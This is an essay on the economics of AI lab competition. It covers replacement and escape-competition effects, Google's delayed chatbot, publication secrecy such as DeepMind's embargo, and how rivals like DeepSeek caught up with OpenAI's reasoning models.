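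When a challenger threatens to make the next jump, the leader has more to gain from it if one firm alone would earn more than two firms would earn together. Here, the leader's gain is 16 − 4, or 12, which is greater than the challenger's 8 because 16 is greater than 4 + 8. The condition usually holds when the two firms sell similar products, because they cut prices to win each other's customers.

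It may be less true of AI models. Many applications use several models at once, and some releases mostly bring in new usage. Anthropic's revenue rose in a quarter when, in one close observer's view, its models had fallen behind OpenAI's. If the leader in the example kept 9 after the challenger's success, it would gain only 7 by succeeding first, and the challenger would again have more reason to do the research.

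The pre-emption argument also assumes that the leader has no established rivals. If OpenAI spends heavily to keep a newcomer out, Google and Anthropic share the benefit. Gilbert describes a model by John Vickers in which many similar firms could each make a small improvement. The newcomer gains the most from the improvement because it goes from earning nothing to earning nearly as much as the others, while an existing firm adds only a little to its profit.

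In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a patent shuts the loser out for good, but a leading AI lab gets only a head start of some months before others reach the same capability. If the head start lasts half a year, being first is worth 6 instead of 12 to the leader, and 4 instead of 8 to the challenger. The leader still gains more, but fewer research projects are worth paying for.

In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Stephen Salant also objected that the winner could sell its patent. The monopolist would pay up to 12 for a patent worth 8 to the newcomer, so both would gain from a sale at a price in between. A newcomer that is better at research would then always win the race, and the monopolist would have no reason to outspend it. Such a deal is harder to arrange for an unpatented training method, because the seller's engineers would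 still know how it works after the sale.

### When nobody knows who will succeed

The firm that spends most on research can still lose. Jennifer Reinganum included this uncertainty in a 1983 model, where spending more raises a firm's chance of success in any given month but doesn't guarantee it. She found that a challenger invests more than the leader when the innovation is *drastic*, meaning so much better that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge.

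As an extreme case, suppose that a successful challenger would earn the full 16 and leave the leader with nothing. The leader's gain is then 6 + 10*p*, where *p* is again the chance that the challenger succeeds. If that chance is one in two, the leader gains 11 and the challenger gains 16. The leader's gain reaches 16 only if the challenger is certain to succeed, because otherwise the leader might have kept its old profit without doing anything.

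The leader keeps earning its old profit until the next breakthrough, so faster research ends that income sooner. The challenger has no such income to lose, so it also has more reason to hurry. Reinganum (1984) concluded in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, that lasting monopoly is much less of a worry than their analysis suggests. In her 1985 extension, which models a series of drastic innovations, the current leader invests less than each of its challengers at every stage. Such an industry would keep changing leaders, much as AI has.

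The result doesn't hold for every innovation. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the leader invests more than twice as much as the newcomer. So which of them gains more depends heavily on whether capability jumps are drastic.

Capability jumps mostly haven't been drastic enough to make competing products worthless across an AI company's whole business. OpenAI's revenue didn't collapse when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from it in late 2025. But a jump can be that drastic for one kind of work. A customer with problems like those on the AIME exam would not have seen GPT-4o as a substitute for o1. A leader might therefore have good reason to defend its general chatbot business, but much less reason than a challenger to rush to develop a capability that would make one of its own products worthless.

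### Labs that are level with one another

Most of these models have one established seller facing newcomers, but in AI several labs have strong products and the lead often changes within weeks. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studies industries where two firms are either level or one step apart.

When the firms are level, their profit depends on how hard they compete on price. If they avoid a price war, each earns half of what a leader would earn, so moving ahead adds the other half. If they cut prices until neither makes a profit, moving ahead adds all of a leader's profit. The same innovation is then worth twice as much to them because they have no existing profit to lose. Aghion and colleagues call this the *escape-competition effect*. Stronger competition discourages a firm that is behind, because catching up would earn it half of a leader's profit without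 a price war and nothing with one.

The model gives an exact expression for how much research a level firm does:

*n* = √(*h*² + 2*G*) − *h*

The firm's research aims for a success rate *n*, moving ahead would add *G* to its profit, and a follower catches up by copying for free at rate *h*. With no copying, doubling *G* raises *n* by about 41%. Copying lowers *n*, so a lab does less research to get ahead if it expects rivals to copy the result quickly. If *G* is 0.5, for example, *n* is 1 when *h* is zero and about 0.41 when *h* is 1.

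To test the theory, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 British companies in seventeen industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and they measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The pattern remained when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and the competition regulator's rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused. The rise and fall were also steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

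That is fairly strong evidence for those industries, but it predates the current AI labs, and patents are a poor measure of research that labs keep secret. The case for applying the theory to AI is based on analogy. The leading labs are close in capability, and prices fall quickly once several of them offer the same thing, so a lab that only matches its rivals can't expect to earn much for long.

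In the simple version of the theory, a firm that is one step ahead does no research. Whenever the leader advances, its rival automatically copies the previous step, so the gap never widens, and the leader's profit depends only on the gap. This clearly doesn't fit leading AI labs, which spend billions on their next model. The mismatch probably arises because the theory holds customers' total spending constant, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year. In a growing market, a leader can profit from another jump even if the gap stays the same, because the better model does work that customers weren't paying any lab to do before. Rivals also need some time to copy an advance.

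### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes it as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better, but Google didn't release it widely. Google made most of its money from advertising next to search results, and people could ask a chatbot what they would otherwise have searched for. OpenAI had no search business to protect, but by Arrow's reasoning, a good chatbot would have replaced some of Google's own profit.

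ChatGPT changed what Google could expect to earn by waiting. Google reportedly declared a "code red", and Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* adds that it sought help from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Fortune (2023) reported that Google launched a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and one day before Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of Bing with ChatGPT built in. Google already had the underlying technology, so the main change in those ten weeks was the threat from rivals. In the example, this corresponds to the gain rising from 6 to 12.

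People at Google explained the delay differently. Soon after ChatGPT came out, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. In 2026 Pichai said that Google had held LaMDA back because it wasn't reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Pichai has an obvious interest in giving that reason, since it sounds better than protecting advertising revenue. But Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Big Technology much the same after he left Google. He blamed worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist messages.

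TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* treats Google's concerns about its business, reputation and customer relationships as a single kind of incumbent caution. A start-up has less of all three to lose, but it matters which of them held Google back. If Google feared embarrassing errors, it would have released a more reliable LaMDA, whereas if it feared for its search profits, a more reliable LaMDA would have worried it more. ChatGPT's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because it threatened search and also showed that the public would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes. The replacement effect may have contributed to the delay, but the direct testimony is about reputation.

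Google's delay was also in releasing a product, while Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery, and Reinganum wrote about investing in research. Google had invented the Transformer and built LaMDA, so its established business hadn't stopped it from doing the research. The business it had to protect was search, whereas a company whose main product is already a chatbot has less to fear from selling a better one.

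### Labs that replace their own models

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 after four months, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If the replacement effect were the main influence on these labs, they would presumably sell each model for longer.

Existing profit discourages a new release only if the profit would have lasted. A lab that expects rivals to take much of its business within months gives up little by replacing its own model first. GPT-5.2 fits this, since OpenAI released it 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took first place. But OpenAI doesn't wait for a rival to overtake it, since it had released GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro while its models were in the lead.

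OpenAI could have good reason to replace its models quickly even with no serious rival. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly fee before and after an upgrade, so a new model replaces very little subscription revenue, and it may be cheaper to run.

A period when the leader had no close rival would help to decide between these explanations. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for nearly a year, and no other OpenAI model overtook it in that time. This is consistent with leaders slowing down when they have no close rival, but a single case can't rule out that the next improvement simply took more than a year to find.

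### Whether computing power and capital favour the leader

A challenger may be unable to pay for the research even if it has more to gain than the leader. Arrow observed that investors tend to underfund research because it is risky. He added that a large corporation can partly solve this problem by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue, so that the successes cover the losses from the failures.

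Google comes much closer to this description than OpenAI, which spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in revenue. PPC Land describes Google's infrastructure spending as a $180 billion bet, and Google has a huge advertising business to help pay for it. Large, established companies therefore have an advantage in capital, but they don't always have the best models. In early 2023, Google was behind OpenAI in chatbots but had far more money.

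A large customer base makes some research more valuable. A technique that cut the cost of running models by 10% would have saved OpenAI about $880 million in 2025, but would have saved a lab with a tenth of the usage about $88 million. Gilbert found modest support across other industries for the idea that large firms gain more from making their processes cheaper, but little evidence that concentrated markets produce more new products. The leader's size is therefore a clearer advantage in making models cheaper to run than in making them more capable.

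Experience may help the leader as well. In Reinganum's model, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so past research can't put it ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, which Drew Fudenberg and colleagues published in 1983, drops that assumption. If success is certain once a firm has done enough research, a follower that is far enough behind knows it will lose and gives up. A follower with some chance of jumping ahead keeps competing.

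Even then, the leader doesn't necessarily do more research. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader sometimes cuts its spending and relies on the knowledge it has built up, while the follower spends more to catch up. Challengers in AI have kept investing and have repeatedly taken first place, so they evidently don't regard the leader's experience as decisive. How much that experience protects the leader depends on how much of it challengers have to rebuild themselves rather than read about.

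## Why labs do the research themselves and keep it unpublished

A leading lab could save much of its research spending if it could read about the next breakthrough in a rival's paper. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5. AI companies have benefited from others' research before. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti in early 2024 that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia".

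Relying on research published by others works badly for a leading AI developer today, because published results arrive late and a lab that does no research of its own has trouble using them.

### Waiting for someone else's paper

Suppose a rival starts selling a model in March that uses a better training method, then publishes the method in July. A leading lab that starts work in July and needs three months to train and test its own version can't sell a comparable model until October, seven months after the rival. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so first place would probably have changed hands several times by then.

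A leading lab can also learn less from others' research than anyone else can, because few others work at the frontier. University researchers often can't afford the computing power. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told Albergotti that even Stanford researchers complained of having too little computing power for their doctoral work.

American companies faced a similar shortage a century ago. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues used data on individual firms from the 1920s and 1930s to study why some took up basic science. Inventions increasingly relied on science, but American universities lagged behind the frontier. Firms near the frontier in fields that universities neglected were likely to invest in research themselves, especially large firms in concentrated industries, which could keep more of the benefit. The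 leading AI labs fit this description fairly well, although universities now lack computing power more than knowledge.

Some people inside the labs still expect major advances from universities. In 2024, Deep Ganguli, a research scientist at Anthropic, thought the next big breakthroughs would probably come from academics, provided they had enough computing power and data. A leading developer has good reason to keep reading academic papers, but it can't plan its next model around a discovery that may not come.

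### What a paper leaves out

A paper usually describes the experiment that worked, but includes much less about the ones that failed or how the researchers could tell early on that a training run was going wrong. Economists use the term *tacit knowledge* for know-how that people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down.

In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found evidence that university knowledge affected the research and development of established American firms only when it reached them in an invention or in a person with a PhD. They used changes in federal research budgets that came from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, and so had little to do with what any company needed. AI papers may pass knowledge to companies more easily, since some come with working code, which is closer to an invention than to an article.

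A lab also has to adapt a borrowed method to its own systems. DeepMind's rule for dividing a computing budget was easy to reuse because it amounts to a simple ratio. A reinforcement learning method depends much more on a lab's data, practice tasks and chips, so the lab has to adjust it by experiment, which is itself research.

In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm gets two things from research, namely new findings and a better ability to use other people's. Economists call that ability *absorptive capacity*. A simplified version of their idea is

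*K* = *M* + *a* × *T*

where *K* is the useful knowledge a lab gains, *M* is what it discovers itself, *T* is what everyone else discloses, and *a* is the share of *T* that the lab can use. The important assumption is that *a* rises with *M*.

Suppose other labs disclose 100 units of knowledge. A lab that does no research can use a tenth of it and gains 10. A lab that discovers 20 units itself, and learns enough from doing so to use half of what the others disclose, gains 70. Its own research added 60 units, 40 of which came from being able to use more of the other labs' disclosures. On this view, freely available knowledge can make a company's own research more valuable.

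The effect shrinks as labs stop publishing. If others disclose only 20 units, the same research adds 28 instead of 60. The American companies of the 1920s took up science when universities had relatively little for them to absorb, so absorptive capacity probably wasn't their main reason. For a leading AI lab, absorptive capacity better explains why the lab keeps a broad research staff than why it spends billions looking for the next jump.

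### How companies respond when rivals use their research

The most detailed study of what happens when research leaks is Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by employees of American public companies, published between 1980 and 2015, to the patents that cite them. A citation in the company's own patents means it is using its research, while one in a rival's patents means the research has spilled over. The figures below come from their 2020 working paper of the same title, which covers 3,807 manufacturers and gives each outside citation more weight the more the two companies' products overlap.

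Simply comparing a company's publications with its rivals' patents could hide the harm from spillovers. When a field becomes promising, the company publishes more and its rivals patent more, even if those patents are hurting the company. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in rivals' patenting that were unrelated to the field's promise. They used state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others, and at different times, as what economists call an *instrumental variable*. They predicted each rival's patents from its tax credits and used only that predicted part to estimate the effect of spillovers.

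| Change | Effect on papers per year: simple comparison | Effect on papers per year: with tax credits | Effect on market value relative to assets: simple comparison | Effect on market value relative to assets: with tax credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more citations from the company's own patents | +0.7% | +0.9% | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| 10% more citations from rivals' patents | −0.7% | −1.4% | −0.3% | −3.8% |

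Companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. For a company that publishes about twenty papers a year, each additional citation from its own patents was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, and each additional citation from a rival with about 0.2 fewer.

The result for papers is statistically strong, but the estimate of −3.8% for market value is much less certain, and the data are nearly compatible with no effect. The tax credits also don't help estimate the effect of a company using its own research, so that estimate may be too high. Arora and colleagues don't claim that any of these relationships is causal. The tax-credit method may also count some ordinary competition as spillover, because a rival whose research becomes cheaper will probably make better products, which hurts the company even if the rival never reads its papers.

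In the working paper, Arora and colleagues also try to explain why companies came to publish about 60% fewer papers relative to their sales. Over the period, rivals' use of corporate science rose by about 350% and companies' use of their own rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes could account for up to 40% of the fall. That looks too high, because they scale up the effect of a small change in proportion to a very large one. They estimated the relationship in logarithms, so the effect should compound. Compounding the same numbers gives about 13% fewer papers, or roughly a fifth of the fall.

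Papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 citations from other companies on average, compared with 0.1 for the rest. The research most useful to a company is also what its rivals most want, so an AI lab that published what it found useful and hid the rest would still be helping its rivals.

### Withholding the paper instead of dropping the research

Arora and colleagues measure research by counting papers. In their data, a company that stops publishing but does as much research as before looks the same as one that closes its laboratory.

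Many companies did cut back on research in the decades studied. Research fell from over 31% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, a measure that doesn't depend on how many papers they published. DuPont closed its central research laboratory in 2016. In a separate study covering 1980 to 2007, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi link the decline in company papers to globalisation and narrower businesses, not to a change in publishing habits.

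AI labs have mostly continued to do research but not published it. The theory behind the 2021 study helps explain why. Research benefits a company by making its own innovation cheaper. The company has to weigh that benefit against the cost of the research and the profit it loses when the research also makes innovation cheaper for rivals.

Suppose a project costs 60 and brings in 100 from the company's own use, but the company loses 50 in profit if rivals can read about it. If the company has to publish, it would lose 10 overall, so it won't start the project. If it can keep the work unpublished and rivals work out only a fifth of the method, the lost profit falls to 10 and the project makes 30.

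A company that can keep secrets may do more research than one that has to publish, at least in the simplest version of the theory, where neither firm changes its own innovation in response to the other's. If the firms do react to each other, the theory gives no definite answer about how much research a company will do.

### Patents, secrecy and lead time

A patent is the traditional way to publish an invention and still stop others from using it. In 1983, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred manufacturing industries about how they protected their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987) reports that patents often protect much less than the "perfect appropriability" they give in theory for a limited time, and that aircraft and semiconductor makers relied mainly on lead time and on getting better with experience.

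Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*. Firms typically protected their inventions in several ways at once, including patents, secrecy, lead time, and their own marketing and manufacturing. They emphasized secrecy and lead time most and patents least. *How Companies Choose these Tools* reports that the drug industry is the main exception in both surveys, and that patents had become somewhat more important to large companies by the second.

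These surveys recorded research managers' opinions of each form of protection, not what it earned, and they covered manufacturers decades before the current AI labs existed. The low ranking of patents probably applies to AI labs better than the other findings do. A lab that patented a training method would have to describe it publicly, and would then struggle to find out whether a rival was using it, since training happens on the rival's own computers. A patent also takes years to obtain, and the method may be out of date by then.

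Secrecy may protect a training method better than it protects many manufactured goods. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a customer who uses a model through an API sees only its answers. However, AI staff often change employers and take what they know with them. The value of lead time is the hardest part of the comparison with manufacturing to apply to AI, because an aircraft maker's head start can last for years, while a lab's usually lasts weeks or months. The lab therefore has to start selling quickly to benefit much from its lead.

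### Why the same idea is worth more to a lab with computing and customers

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the companies that imitate them. He argued that an idea makes money only when combined with other things, such as factories, sales staff and customer service, which he called *complementary assets*. If the idea is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are hard to copy.

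Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which Arora and colleagues describe, is a good example. Xerox already sold copiers, and it made enough from the center's laser printer to recoup its investment. But it failed to commercialise many of the center's other discoveries, and companies such as Apple, Microsoft and 3Com benefited from them.

In AI, the main complementary assets are computing power and customers. Suppose a start-up with twenty employees and a leading lab both learn a method that makes models much better at writing software. The start-up has to raise money, rent chips and persuade companies to try an unfamiliar product. The lab can use the method in its next model and offer that model to millions of existing users within months. The start-up might earn more by selling itself to the lab than by competing.

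When Google, OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a method, the other two can use it almost as easily, because all three have large amounts of computing and many customers. Smaller labs may not be able to do much with the published method.

Leading AI labs sell very similar products, so more of what they publish would help a direct competitor than was the case for the companies in the 2021 study. In that study, a company whose papers received any citations got 8.6 a year from other companies' patents. The figure fell to 3.1 when Arora and colleagues gave less weight to companies that sold different products, so much of the research was used by firms in other markets, where it did the publishing company no harm.

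### DeepMind's embargo and what labs still publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo, which applied to "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an extract on Slashdot. Researchers often needed approval from several people to publish. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

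DeepMind defended the changes by saying it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

The six-month embargo suggests a commercial motive. It is longer than most leads last, so DeepMind can build a method into a product and sell it before rivals can read about it. After that, publishing gives rivals little advantage and still brings scientific credit. The embargo makes less sense as a safety measure, because a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later.

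Anthropic decides what to publish more by subject, releasing safety research but not its findings about capabilities. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved there from DeepMind in March 2025, explains why in *Career Update* (2025). As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't regard training the best models and designing products as research, and it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

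Labs also tend to publish their models' test results. A high score advertises a model without revealing how to build it. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly disclosed evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Research outside a lab's main business is also safer to share. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the scientific AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing such a project so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold seems a poor example of research to withhold, though, because it would give rival chatbot makers little help.

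The transparency index covers disclosure more broadly, but it doesn't count papers or measure how soon they appear. The average score was 37 in 2023, then rose before falling back to roughly that level in 2025. Much of the rise came from companies giving the researchers information that they hadn't previously made public. Differences between companies in 2025 are more useful than changes over time because all the companies faced the same new questions that year.

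| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta's change is the most striking. In early 2024, Albergotti called it the "lone outlier" for making its research public while other companies went quiet about theirs. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score on the transparency index then fell from 60 to 31. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last.

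Mistral's score may have fallen partly because the company put less effort into reporting. It didn't submit a report in 2025, so Wan and colleagues collected the information themselves, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. But Anthropic didn't submit one either, and its score fell by only five points.

IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, has the highest score in the index's history, 95. The other companies that focus on business customers also scored better than those that sell to consumers. Business customers may ask more questions about what they are buying, which would give a lab a commercial reason to disclose more.

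### What secrecy costs the lab

Researchers who want to publish may leave. Carlini left Google after seven years because, he said, getting papers approved had become so difficult that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. But he studies security flaws, and he moved to Anthropic, which also keeps its training methods secret. His case suggests that a lab can withhold those methods without losing people like him, as long as it lets them publish about flaws and risks. He admits that Anthropic gave him some special treatment, so a less prominent researcher might not get the same freedom.

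When labs disclose less, they also lose checking by outsiders, who might have found their mistakes for free. None of the thirteen companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. A model trained on the test questions can get a high score without being more capable, and customers have no good way to tell whether this has happened.

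Google had a related problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released as a public preview three weeks before publishing a six-page report on it. In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the report had no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google lost trust by delaying or withholding information that would do little to help a rival copy the model.

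Labs can also withhold findings that other labs need for safety. According to Sherwood News, the scientists who spoke to the Financial Times said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The reason for withholding the work on OpenAI's models is less clear, but DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would publish weaknesses in Google's models in return. If many models share a weakness that one lab keeps secret, the other labs have to discover it themselves, and a serious accident at one of them could damage public trust in all of them.

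A lab that keeps an idea secret also gives up whatever others would have added to it. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler design for computer processors that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because the company had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard about the design five years later and spent years developing it with government money. RISC processors now run nearly every smartphone.

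A company that publishes its research doesn't necessarily benefit when outsiders improve on it. After two scientists at IBM's Zurich laboratory discovered high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, groups at Bell Labs and several universities made important further discoveries within months. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher whom Arora and colleagues quote, pointed out that IBM would have had to share any profits with the holders of the later patents.

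Secrecy also leads several labs to pay for the same discoveries. OpenAI spent around $15 billion on research and development in 2025. If a tenth of that went on rediscovering what Google or Anthropic already knew, the duplication cost it $1.5 billion, though nobody outside the labs knows the real share. OpenAI would save that money only if its rivals published their methods, and publishing its own wouldn't help. Each lab therefore has good reason to want the others to publish, but little reason to publish first.

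## How rivals catch up without publication

OpenAI never published how it built o1, but about four months later a Chinese competitor released a model with similar mathematics scores. A rival that can't read the leader's method may discover it independently, or learn from the leader's announcement that such a model is possible. It may also hire the leader's researchers, train its own model on answers from the leader's model, or read about the method in another lab's paper. Only some of these routes depend on the leader selling the model, so delaying its sale doesn't slow the others.

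### Discovering the same thing independently

Leading labs read the same older papers, use similar chips and notice the same weaknesses in their models, so two of them can easily be working on the same idea at once. In that case the rival learns nothing from the leader, and the leader's release date doesn't affect how soon the rival catches up.

It is hard to measure how long independent discovery takes, because rivals usually hear about the leader's result before finishing their own work. Ben Cottier estimated it for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his 2022 case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier work on how models improve with size, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months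 later. This estimate is his judgement, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta took 23 months to finish OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, and let researchers request its weights. Access to computing power was the main obstacle for the developers Cottier studied, followed by engineering expertise. Waiting made training cheaper, partly because chips improved. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. These developers also had OpenAI's paper to work from, so a rival without it might have taken longer.

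### Learning that it can be done

Suppose a lab thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working. Trying it would cost $500 million, and success would be worth $2 billion. The expected return is $400 million, so the lab leaves the idea alone. Then a competitor announces a model that seems to use it. If the lab now puts the chance at 80%, the expected return is $1.6 billion, and it starts work the next day, even though it has learned almost nothing about how to make the idea work.

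Seeing what GPT-3 could do seems to have helped rivals catch up. Cottier found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model, but didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the developers in his study.

Rivals learn what a new model can do from its announcement, even if they can't yet buy the model. A lab that wants customers can't keep this secret, because it has to tell them what the model can do. The news helps rivals more the further it narrows their search for a method, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 narrowed that search a good deal.

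### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method behind o1 and published graphs showing the model's accuracy on the AIME exam rising steadily with more training and more time to think. It also released o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems. It didn't describe the algorithm, the practice problems or how it rewarded the model.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining the training. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe first training a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but had no training in following instructions. For each practice problem, the model wrote sixteen answers. A simple program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the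 model had laid out its reasoning in the required format. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, then compared each answer with the other fifteen:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the average reward of the sixteen answers and *s* is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all sixteen are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

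R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 by adding thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

| Test | o1, as announced in September 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |

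R1 roughly matched the o1 that OpenAI had announced, but was somewhat behind on science. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences between their scores mean little.

DeepSeek's researchers introduced their training method in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, so they didn't get the algorithm from OpenAI. They may still have learned from o1 that the method was worth using at a much larger scale. The four months between the two announcements don't measure how long DeepSeek needed to respond to o1, since some of the work came earlier.

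Whether DeepSeek also copied OpenAI's outputs is disputed. In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on those outputs. DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its paper for Nature that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include this text intentionally.

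Those answers could have mattered, because the method works only if the base model sometimes gets a problem right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes this point and adds that V3-Base was already a good guesser, possibly in part because of other models' outputs. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, so ordinary web pages can't have contained much of it.

Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, because other labs had replicated its approach with good results. Those replications are good evidence that a lab can build such a model without copying, but they don't show whether DeepSeek did, and outsiders can't check because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

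### When another lab publishes the method

After R1, a lab no longer needed OpenAI's method to build a reasoning model. DeepSeek's paper gives the reward rules, the main training settings and the approximate number of practice problems in each subject. The version in Nature added that training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

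A leader's method stays secret only until another lab works it out and publishes it. Suppose five rivals each have a 20% chance of doing both within six months. If their chances are independent, the method has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of staying secret for that long. The chance is higher if the rivals tend to succeed or fail together, which is likely when they all follow the same hints. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers is of little use if another lab publishes the same idea in month four.

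A challenger may be more willing to publish than the leader because it has less revenue to lose and more reputation to gain. By September 2025, users had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there.

The leader's release can prompt other labs to try to reproduce it, as o1 did, but it doesn't determine when they publish. Once they publish a method, another developer with enough computing power can start work on it the same day, though it still has to adapt the method to its own model.

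### Researchers who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival brings much of the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. The new employer can use some of it immediately, although it still needs its own code, data and training runs. Knowledge can spread this way even before a release, because a researcher may know about a model that the old employer hasn't announced.

Companies pay a great deal for such people. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from the start-up Character.ai, in a deal that brought its co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. Shazeer, who had co-written the Transformer paper and helped build LaMDA, left again in June 2026 for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving from DeepMind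 to Anthropic. Neither has given his reasons publicly.

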